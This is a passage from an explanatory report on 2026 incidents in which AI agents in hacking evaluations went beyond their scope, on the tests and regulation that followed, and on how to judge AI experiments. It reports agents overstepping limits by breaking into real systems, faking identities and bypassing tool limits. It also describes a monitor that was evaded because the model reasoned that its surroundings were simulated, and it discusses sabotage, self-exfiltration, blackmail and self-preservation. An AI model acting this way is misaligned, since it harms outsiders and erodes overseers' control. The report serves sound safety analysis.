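Opus 4.7 had a different problem, because it had recognised that its target was a real company. When the researchers interrupted it to ask, it said so in 89% of answers. It also claimed in 75% of answers to have permission, usually on the assumption that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. The researchers therefore compared cues that the company was real with cues that the attack was unauthorised:

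| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to bypass a login | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the setting was real had almost no effect. The percentages appear to be fractions of 48 reruns, so the difference between 69% and 67% would be a single run. By contrast, the notice forbidding access cut the more harmful actions to a tenth of their original rate, and the operator's note stopped them entirely.

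These results partly support the July explanation. One sentence from the testers about which systems were off limits might well have prevented the worst incident involving Opus 4.7. But the model addressed ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it answered every time that nobody had. It could recognise that it lacked authorisation but almost never checked without being asked, which is a serious fault in an agent with access to other people's systems.

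Resampling also undermined Anthropic's July suggestion that more advanced models might respond better, for which it had cited the internal research model's decision to stop. When researchers replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. It backed off in every rerun when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, and in none when they replaced the real company's name with an invented one.

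The model rarely stopped within ten actions, but it might have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. But if the same reasoning led it to the same conclusion each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. In another variation, the researchers gave the model a way to end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed, and it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target.

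Reminders became less effective within a few turns. When the researchers told Mythos 5 to deal only with systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% if it had taken one turn since the reminder, and 40% if it had taken three. Testers who state the limits once, at the start of a run lasting many hours, may therefore get less protection than they expect.

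The method has weaknesses. The reruns begin partway through a transcript in which the model has already misbehaved, so the model may be continuing the pattern. Language models also supplied some of the simulated replies and judged most of the results. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it now considers one decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The company chose the other version because employees found it much more usable.

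### The simulated replication

To test more models, Anthropic simulated the incidents, using another AI model to stand in for the internet. In the main simulation, a model could get the flag only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

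The two newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. In the replication they were right, and nobody could have been hurt. A model that attacks a company it has correctly recognized as fake has not shown that it would attack a real one. But a dangerous model that always finds some reason to call its surroundings fake would behave the same way.

Suppose that a model does harm only after concluding that its surroundings are simulated. Its rate of harm is then

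$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{concludes "simulated"}) \times P(\text{harm after concluding it})$$

The replication measures both quantities where the conclusion is true. For real systems, the first quantity is the chance of reaching the same conclusion when it is false, which the replication cannot measure. In this invented example, two models have the same score in the replication but differ greatly in the danger they pose:

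| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Concludes "simulated" when this is true | 60% | 60% |
| Concludes "simulated" when this is false | 2% | 55% |
| Does harm after concluding it | 55% | 55% |
| Rate of harm in the replication | 33% | 33% |
| Rate of harm on real systems | 1.1% | 30% |

Improvement between models is also hard to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 partly because they were less likely to conclude, correctly, that they were in a simulation. They may be more cautious, which would make them safer everywhere, or just worse at recognising this particular simulation. But they were also less likely to do severe harm when they did reach that conclusion, which is better evidence of improvement.

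The most direct test would be to run the models against real companies, but that would repeat the original harm. Replaying the incident transcripts avoids part of the difficulty, because the evidence in them came from the real internet and a model that calls it simulated is mistaken. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, Opus 5 declined to take the next step in every rerun, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Mythos 5 in 23%. But on the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined. Each rerun covered a single turn, in a history that another model had written.

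The absolute rates in the replication are probably higher than an ordinary test would produce, because the AI model running it was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also does not know how often similar conditions arise in actual use.

Two other replications gave mixed evidence on whether Mythos 5 was an exception. In ordinary programming tasks that a model could finish only by crossing the boundary of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in none, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models across the replications. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's released models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks it could cheat at attacked in 38% of runs.

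### The British test and the October report

One excuse for the behaviour of Anthropic's models does not apply in AISI's case, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

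In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being vigilant.

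AISI acknowledged that it had contributed to the behaviour. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and errors in some prompts made the exercise appear impossible within the rules. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI said the agent was trying to complete the exercise it had been given, and Anthropic found the same in its four incidents. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* described the AISI case in terms that suggest the agents had aims of their own.

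Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes actions that were much less harmful but arose in more ordinary work. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than in the earlier incidents.

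*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, points out that the tasks Anthropic described in detail, which included web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, had nothing to do with hacking. In most cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of this, but noted that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. It turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring.

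### A warning, a badly secured test or publicity

The incidents are unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful new models, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether they were. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell. OpenAI also locked away the research model and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

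Suspicion of the companies' accounts is more reasonable. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. OpenAI later decided which dates METR could examine, and Anthropic's first account was too favourable to its models. A company can also benefit from publicity about an incident it did not stage.

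The case for blaming the tests' security is much stronger. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI resumed the tests despite several warnings. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Impossible tasks, a broken command for giving up and missing instructions about scope also made the behaviour more likely.

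But while poor security explains how the agents could reach outsiders, it doesn't explain why they carried on when they had reason to think they had reached them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covered the September findings but still concluded that the model had simply believed the false set-up. That conclusion is close to the July explanation, which the report containing those findings had withdrawn. It doesn't fit Opus 4.7, which had identified its target as real, or the OpenAI agents that called the attack unauthorised and then joined it.

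OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the world, while its technical report described an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. Both can be true, because a rare event can expose a widespread weakness. In tests run by three organisations, models from two companies responded to obstacles by taking actions nobody had allowed. The October report found a milder form of this behaviour in everyday tasks, which is the best evidence that the problem extends beyond hacking exercises.

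The incidents do not provide a rate for agents in general. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and nine out of 43 is about one in five. The total of 141,006 covers many models and includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did. The total of 43 covers one model that had access throughout, in an exercise that sometimes seemed impossible. Neither rate describes customers' use, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

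Released products also have safeguards that these tests lacked. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions from its products. Anthropic ran its first three incidents through the filters on its public models. The filters would have blocked all three, and they reacted almost immediately because the instructions described a hacking exercise. This shows that an ordinary customer could not easily have set such a task, but it is weaker evidence that the filters would stop an agent that starts doing something it shouldn't while filling in a form.

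A second safeguard, which reviews an agent's individual actions in Anthropic's programming product, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Another monitor, which Anthropic uses to review internal activity afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when researchers hid that reasoning. The biased reasoning that let the model continue would therefore have hidden the incident from the people responsible for catching it.

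Not all models in use have these protections. Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, partly for defensive work. In August, Anthropic was still developing rules for how those partners should run the model.

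## Models with public effects before release: Claude Mythos Preview and the law on research

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, but withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce misleading articles and spam. It released progressively larger versions over the following months, and the largest in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

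In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It soon affected people who had no access to it, as selected companies used it to repair programs that much of the public relies on and Anthropic's staff were already using it heavily in their own work.

### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers) within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair flaws before attackers had similar models,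 and it did not plan a general release.

Anthropic described three examples of flaws that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

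These results avoid one weakness of the blackmail tests because the software was real. A flaw in OpenBSD exists whether or not the model suspects a test, and OpenBSD's maintainers can check it. But in April outsiders could check very few of the flaws. Anthropic reported that over 99% were still unrepaired, so it could not responsibly publish the details. For many of them it published cryptographic hashes. These short codes will later let anyone confirm that Anthropic had written a particular description by that date, but they are not evidence that the flaws are serious.

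The comparison with earlier models is also rough. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. It also reported that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, thought Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands" of flaws. These totals depend on how much software people search and how long they run the model, as well as how good the model is.

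### What outside testers confirmed

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first, so the failure does not show how well it would attack the equipment.

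AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network, so the results measure capability, not propensity. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

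Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, took this to mean that it was still unclear whether Anthropic's warnings were justified. That is right about well-defended systems, but AISI had not tested the central claim, that the model could find unknown flaws in major software, so its results were not evidence for or against that claim.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's results of six successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones and three in ten at Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. Solving Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress than the rise from three to six successes at The Last Ones, which could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least that big would appear more than a third of the time.

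AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months, and that by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

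### How companies and governments responded

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called it a departure from how companies had previously released their leading models. Axios soon reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model that it would also offer only to selected companies.

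Anthropic discussed the model with American officials, promised its partners up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said, as quoted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

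Software makers began fixing many more flaws. Martin quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said in November that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. This supports Anthropic's claim that AI can find flaws people had missed for years. But Horne credited AI in general, and the totals do not show how many of the flaws Mythos Preview found.

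### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs designed for authorised security testing that let an AI model look for weaknesses in a computer system and exploit them. The most prominent was Artex, and the NCSC named five others: Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. Attackers ran them with cheap open models, which anybody can download, or with model access bought from illegal resellers.

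The frameworks tried many of an organisation's internet-facing services in quick succession. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks disabled services and others gave the attackers a foothold inside the network. Attackers reportedly used Artex to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

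The attacks only partly match the warnings of April:

| What the April tests and warnings suggested | What the NCSC reported by November |
|---|---|
| AI can find unknown flaws in major software | Software makers were repairing far more flaws, but none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new |
| AI can attack weakly defended networks with little human help | Attackers did this across several sectors |
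| Similar abilities will soon spread to less careful people | Attackers had capable models, but the tools those models used offered nothing a typical attacker lacked |
| Whether AI can defeat well-defended systems is unknown | Standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks |

AISI's cautious conclusion about weakly defended networks held up best. Anthropic's more dramatic findings concerned zero-days, which the autumn attacks did not need. Attacks mainly became faster, more persistent and cheaper. Attackers can still do a lot of damage this way, because they can now find in minutes an exposed password that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

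It is harder to explain why attackers did not use new flaws. Project Glasswing's partners may have repaired the most useful ones in time. Attackers may also have lacked a good enough model, or had so many old flaws to exploit that they had no reason to look for new ones. The public record would look much the same if the defensive effort had worked perfectly or if the danger had been exaggerated.

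According to Martin, experts in early November had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise in attacks. Both statements can be true if Martin's concerned newly discovered flaws and the NCSC's concerned old weaknesses. The size of the rise is uncertain because it depends on which attacks organisations notice and report. The NCSC described the frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, so quieter attacks may have been missed.

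In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argued that progress in leading models had changed the risk for all organisations. This need not conflict with the NCSC's view that the autumn's attackers had used familiar methods, because attackers may not yet be using everything the best models can do.

### How a restricted model reaches outsiders

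Mythos Preview probably had its largest effects through the companies that were allowed to use it. People without access benefited when those companies repaired their software. But attackers can study a published repair to work out what the flaw was, then attack machines that have not installed it, as *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains. Much real harm comes from such unpatched flaws. A hospital that installs updates every six months could therefore become less safe when a company uses Mythos Preview to repair software that the hospital runs.

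Theft would remove the restriction altogether, because somebody who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without Anthropic's filters or monitoring. A thief might not need the weights, since in April Anthropic also had descriptions of thousands of unrepaired flaws that would have been valuable to attackers. The illegal resellers in the NCSC's account are a more ordinary source of leaks, giving people access to a model that its maker never meant them to have.

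An announcement can change behaviour even if nobody outside the developer uses the model. Rivals conclude that a capability is achievable, governments issue alerts, and companies spend money on security. All of this would have happened, at least for a while, even if Anthropic had overstated its results.

Withholding one model also does not restrict access to similar ones. The autumn's attackers could use open models, so keeping Mythos Preview from the public could not have stopped them. At most, the restriction gave defenders time, possibly not much. According to mythos.one, an unofficial wiki, Anthropic released models of the same class on 9 June, two months after the announcement, and the public version passed high-risk requests to an older model. By October, Anthropic was offering security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer filters for those who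 qualified.

### Internal use and missing safeguards

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before any customer did and used it for coding, generating data, training other models and security work, sometimes with little human involvement. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines the risks of this internal use. It leaves out harm through outside use because so few outsiders had access.

The report considers whether the model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide weaknesses in Anthropic's code, corrupt the training data of later models, or copy itself out of the company. Such actions could harm the public much later. For example, if a model hid a weakness in code that went into a product, the product's customers could be harmed even if they had never used the model.

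Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", although it also considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released. These judgements are consistent because Mythos Preview was more capable and worked with less supervision. As with the invoice agents, a model that fails less often can still cause more harm if it does far more work.

Anthropic based the assessment partly on experience, arguing that heavy use of earlier models would have produced warning signs if they had been steadily pursuing harmful goals. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview differed more from its predecessor than earlier models had from theirs. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models. These admissions are more informative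 than the "very low" rating because a company has reasons to be lenient when assessing itself.

Outside researchers were less reassured. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported on a late September briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank that studies AI policy. Chan told reporters that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed." He thought that running models with "cyber safeguards off" might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though he did not name one. He also suspected that companies' published evaluations do not represent how they use their models internally.

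The summer's incidents support Chan only on tests, where the companies had deliberately left safeguards off. They don't show that staff usually work without safeguards. Anthropic's risk report lists monitoring, sandboxes and blocking filters among its protections for internal use, though much of the monitoring happens only after the model has acted.

Chan also remarks that an evaluation result applies only to the version tested, and that staff may be using a version with more permissions and fewer filters.

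### What the EU AI Act excludes

The EU's AI Act regulates AI largely as a product. Many of its rules depend on whether a company has placed a system or model on the market, by first making it available in the EU, or put a system into service, by supplying it for first use. Two provisions exclude research:

- Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development.
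- Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before anybody places it on the market or puts it into service.

According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lawmakers wanted to support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid burdening research, including research aimed at a product.

Both exclusions have limits. A model that helps with research but also writes a company's everyday software does not serve research alone, so Article 2(6) would be hard to apply to it. Article 2(8) stops applying once the model is released or put to use, and other EU law applies even before then. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* adds that Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval, to gather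 data and check that a system meets the rules. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox has reached the real world, but nobody planned a test there, so this limit probably does not apply.

Whether the Act covers a company's internal use of AI is a separate and open question. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research (Pistillo, 2025), notes that the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that a company does this when it gives its staff a system for their work, and that the Act then applies unless the system serves only scientific research. Pistillo also finds possible grounds for applying the Act in its rules for organisations in the EU that use AI and for systems whose output people use there. However, Apollo Research notes that for general-purpose models, as opposed to finished systems,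 the Act's definition of its scope mentions only placing them on the market.

No court has settled how these provisions apply to the models in this and the previous section. The main arguments are roughly these:

| Situation | Why the Act might apply | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| A public model in a test, such as GPT-5.6 Sol | The company had already released it | Few reasons, since Article 2(8) covers only activity before release |
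| A model tested before release, such as the early Opus 4.6 | A provider's duties may cover the development of a model that it later sells | Article 2(8) excludes testing before release |
| A research model never meant for release, such as the one most of OpenAI's agents ran on | Staff may have used it for work other than research | It never reached the market, and its use may have been research alone |
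| An unreleased model in everyday internal use, such as Mythos Preview before April | The company supplied it for its own use, and not only for research | The use may have taken place outside the EU, and the wording on own use concerns systems |

The case for applying the Act is thus weakest for the research model, which did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in.

### The Commission's inquiry

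The European Commission interprets its powers broadly. It told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that companies must assess and reduce serious risks from their most advanced models "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. It also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. If OpenAI had to report that incident, at least some of the Act's duties must apply during testing.

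Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing. Gori also pointed to the EU's product liability rules, which let a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asked whether that argument should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to keep control of the product. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and lawyers were asking whether the Act needed an update to cover the testing phase. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thought the powers already existed and that the Commission's AI Office needed money, expertise and political support to use them.

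Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But the threat of blocking sales is weak when a company doesn't intend to sell the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, noted that a company can also say it has shut down the model and is using another.

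Pandit suggested checking whether companies follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories promise to reassess risks after serious incidents and, according to Pistillo, to continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. Regulators could also specify what they expect companies to do after an incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until they have fixed the problem.

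By 31 July the Commission was talking to both companies, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described an investigation. The companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

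By 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exclusion in Article 2(8). If the Commission takes that view and a company challenges it, the courts may have to decide how far the exclusion extends.

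### California's approach

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, avoids much of this dispute because it explicitly covers internal use. Pistillo quotes its requirement that large developers assess and manage catastrophic risk from "the internal use of" their models. The duty therefore applies even if a developer keeps a model unreleased. The law relies mainly on disclosure, requiring developers to publish a framework that explains how they handle such risks and then to follow it.

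However, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing that OpenAI or Anthropic disclosed about the summer's break-ins comes close to this threshold. The duty to manage internal risk would have mattered only if the developer had foreseen that a similar failure could do far more harm.

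## Standards for judging what an AI experiment shows

California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophes that have not happened, and most of the evidence for such assessments comes from artificial tests. Critics often dismiss these tests because nothing like them occurs in real life. Decades earlier, psychologists argued over the same objection, that laboratory experiments revealed little about ordinary behaviour.

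### What an artificial experiment can establish

The psychologist Douglas Mook answered the complaint in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). One of his examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys. Harlow separated the monkeys from their mothers and gave them two artificial ones, a bare wire frame that held a milk bottle and a frame covered in soft cloth. The monkeys spent most of their time clinging to the cloth. Wild monkeys don't have artificial mothers, and Harlow's monkeys were not a representative sample. But their preference for the cloth contradicted a leading theory that infants become attached to their mothers because mothers feed them. That theory predicted that the monkeys would prefer the frame with the milk.

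Mook argued that many experiments test whether something can happen, not how often it does. Others test a theory's predictions about what will happen in the laboratory, or show that an effect is powerful by producing it in conditions where it should be weak. None of these purposes requires a realistic setting, but researchers who want to know how common something is need both a realistic setting and a representative sample.

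The 2025 blackmail study fits Mook's defence well. A staged office was enough to show that safety training could fail, and some blackmail continued even after a direct instruction against it, when the effect should have been weak. But Mook's argument does not support using the study's blackmail rates to estimate how often office agents blackmail people.

### When a result carries over

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel explained why it is hard to apply a result to a new setting. Before researchers can apply a finding about rats to humans, they need to know that rats and humans are alike in the relevant ways. But if they already knew that much about humans, they might not need the rat study. Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle.

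Steel's solution is to trace how the cause produces the effect in the laboratory, then compare the two settings at the steps where they are most likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, causes liver cancer in rats but has little effect on mice. The liver converts it into a product that damages DNA. Mice neutralise this product quickly and humans do so much less well, so rats are the better guide to the danger for humans. Researchers can learn this by studying liver chemistry, without testing whether aflatoxin causes cancer in people.

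To blackmail somebody, an agent has to find a secret, decide to use it and send the threat without being stopped. In Lynch's view, most agents in 2025 lacked the freedom to send such a threat unstopped, but by February 2026 agents running on OpenClaw had that freedom. The blackmail study's results therefore became relevant to more real settings, even though the models it had tested had not changed.

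The agent's decision is the hardest step to compare, because nobody fully understands how a model reaches one and small changes in wording can alter it. Experiments that change one detail at a time can help. Anthropic found that a notice forbidding access deterred Claude Opus 4.7 far more than evidence that its target was a real company. Anyone applying the result to another company's network should therefore check whether that network displays such a notice.

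### How much one transcript should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move somebody who is undecided between two explanations. If $E$ is the evidence and $A$ and $B$ are the explanations, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under $A$ than under $B$. If the evidence is about equally likely under both, it should barely change the odds, however striking it is.

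In an invented example, researchers publish a transcript in which an office agent makes a mistake, deletes the record of it and tells its manager that all went well. A reader initially assigns a 50% probability that the agent never does this, 40% that it does so on one in 200 of the prompts the researchers write, and 10% that it does so on one in five. The reader also allows a one-in-1,000 chance that, if the agent never does this, the researchers would still publish such a transcript by mistake, perhaps because they misread a routine clean-up of files.

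| How often the agent does it | Before the transcript | Researchers tried one prompt | They tried 500 and published one success, without saying how many others there were | They tried 500 and reported exactly one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 200 prompts | 40% | 9% | 79% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 5 prompts | 10% | 89% | 21% | 0% |

The transcript is the same in all three cases, and it is strong evidence that the behaviour is possible, no matter how many prompts the researchers tried.

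Whether the transcript is evidence that the behaviour is common depends entirely on the number of attempts. If the researchers tried one prompt, the transcript is 40 times as likely at a rate of one in five as at a rate of one in 200. If they tried 500, they would almost certainly get at least one success at the higher rate, but they would also have a 92% chance of getting one at the lower rate, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.09. The probability of the higher rate still rises from 10% to 21%, but almost entirely because the transcript rules out the possibility that the behaviour never occurs. If the researchers also report that only one of the 500 prompts worked, the higher rate is no longer credible, because it would have produced about 100 successes.

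The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but researchers revise a prompt that nearly worked, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. They may then run the finished prompt 100 times and report a 90% success rate for a prompt they selected because it works. Even a count of every attempt covers only the researchers' prompts, and users may write very different ones.

### An audit of 19 studies

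In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) applied the same standard to some of the best-known experiments. They define loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and they concentrate on systems that seek power and resist correction. They took eight properties from published accounts of how loss of control might happen and chose 19 studies that test for them. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 results to score.

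Most of the properties are easy to recognise, such as persuasion, self-preservation, strategic deception, agency (pursuing goals independently) and autonomous replication (a model making and maintaining copies of itself). Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how developers score a model's behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. Situational awareness is a model's ability to identify what it is and its circumstances, and to act on that information.

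Three of the researchers independently rated each result's construct validity, external validity and content validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. Content validity is how fully a test covers the property in question. For example, a test of persuasion that uses only short written debates would have low content validity.

A single rating of "insufficient" made a result "speculative". A result with at least two ratings of "reasonable" became "highly plausible" if it supported the property and "highly implausible" if it counted against it. All other results were "weakly" plausible or implausible. The researchers then combined the results for each property, mostly by following the best evidence unless other results contradicted it. They also estimated what stricter and more lenient raters would have concluded.

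| Property | Results for and against | Verdict | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
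| Reward hacking | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

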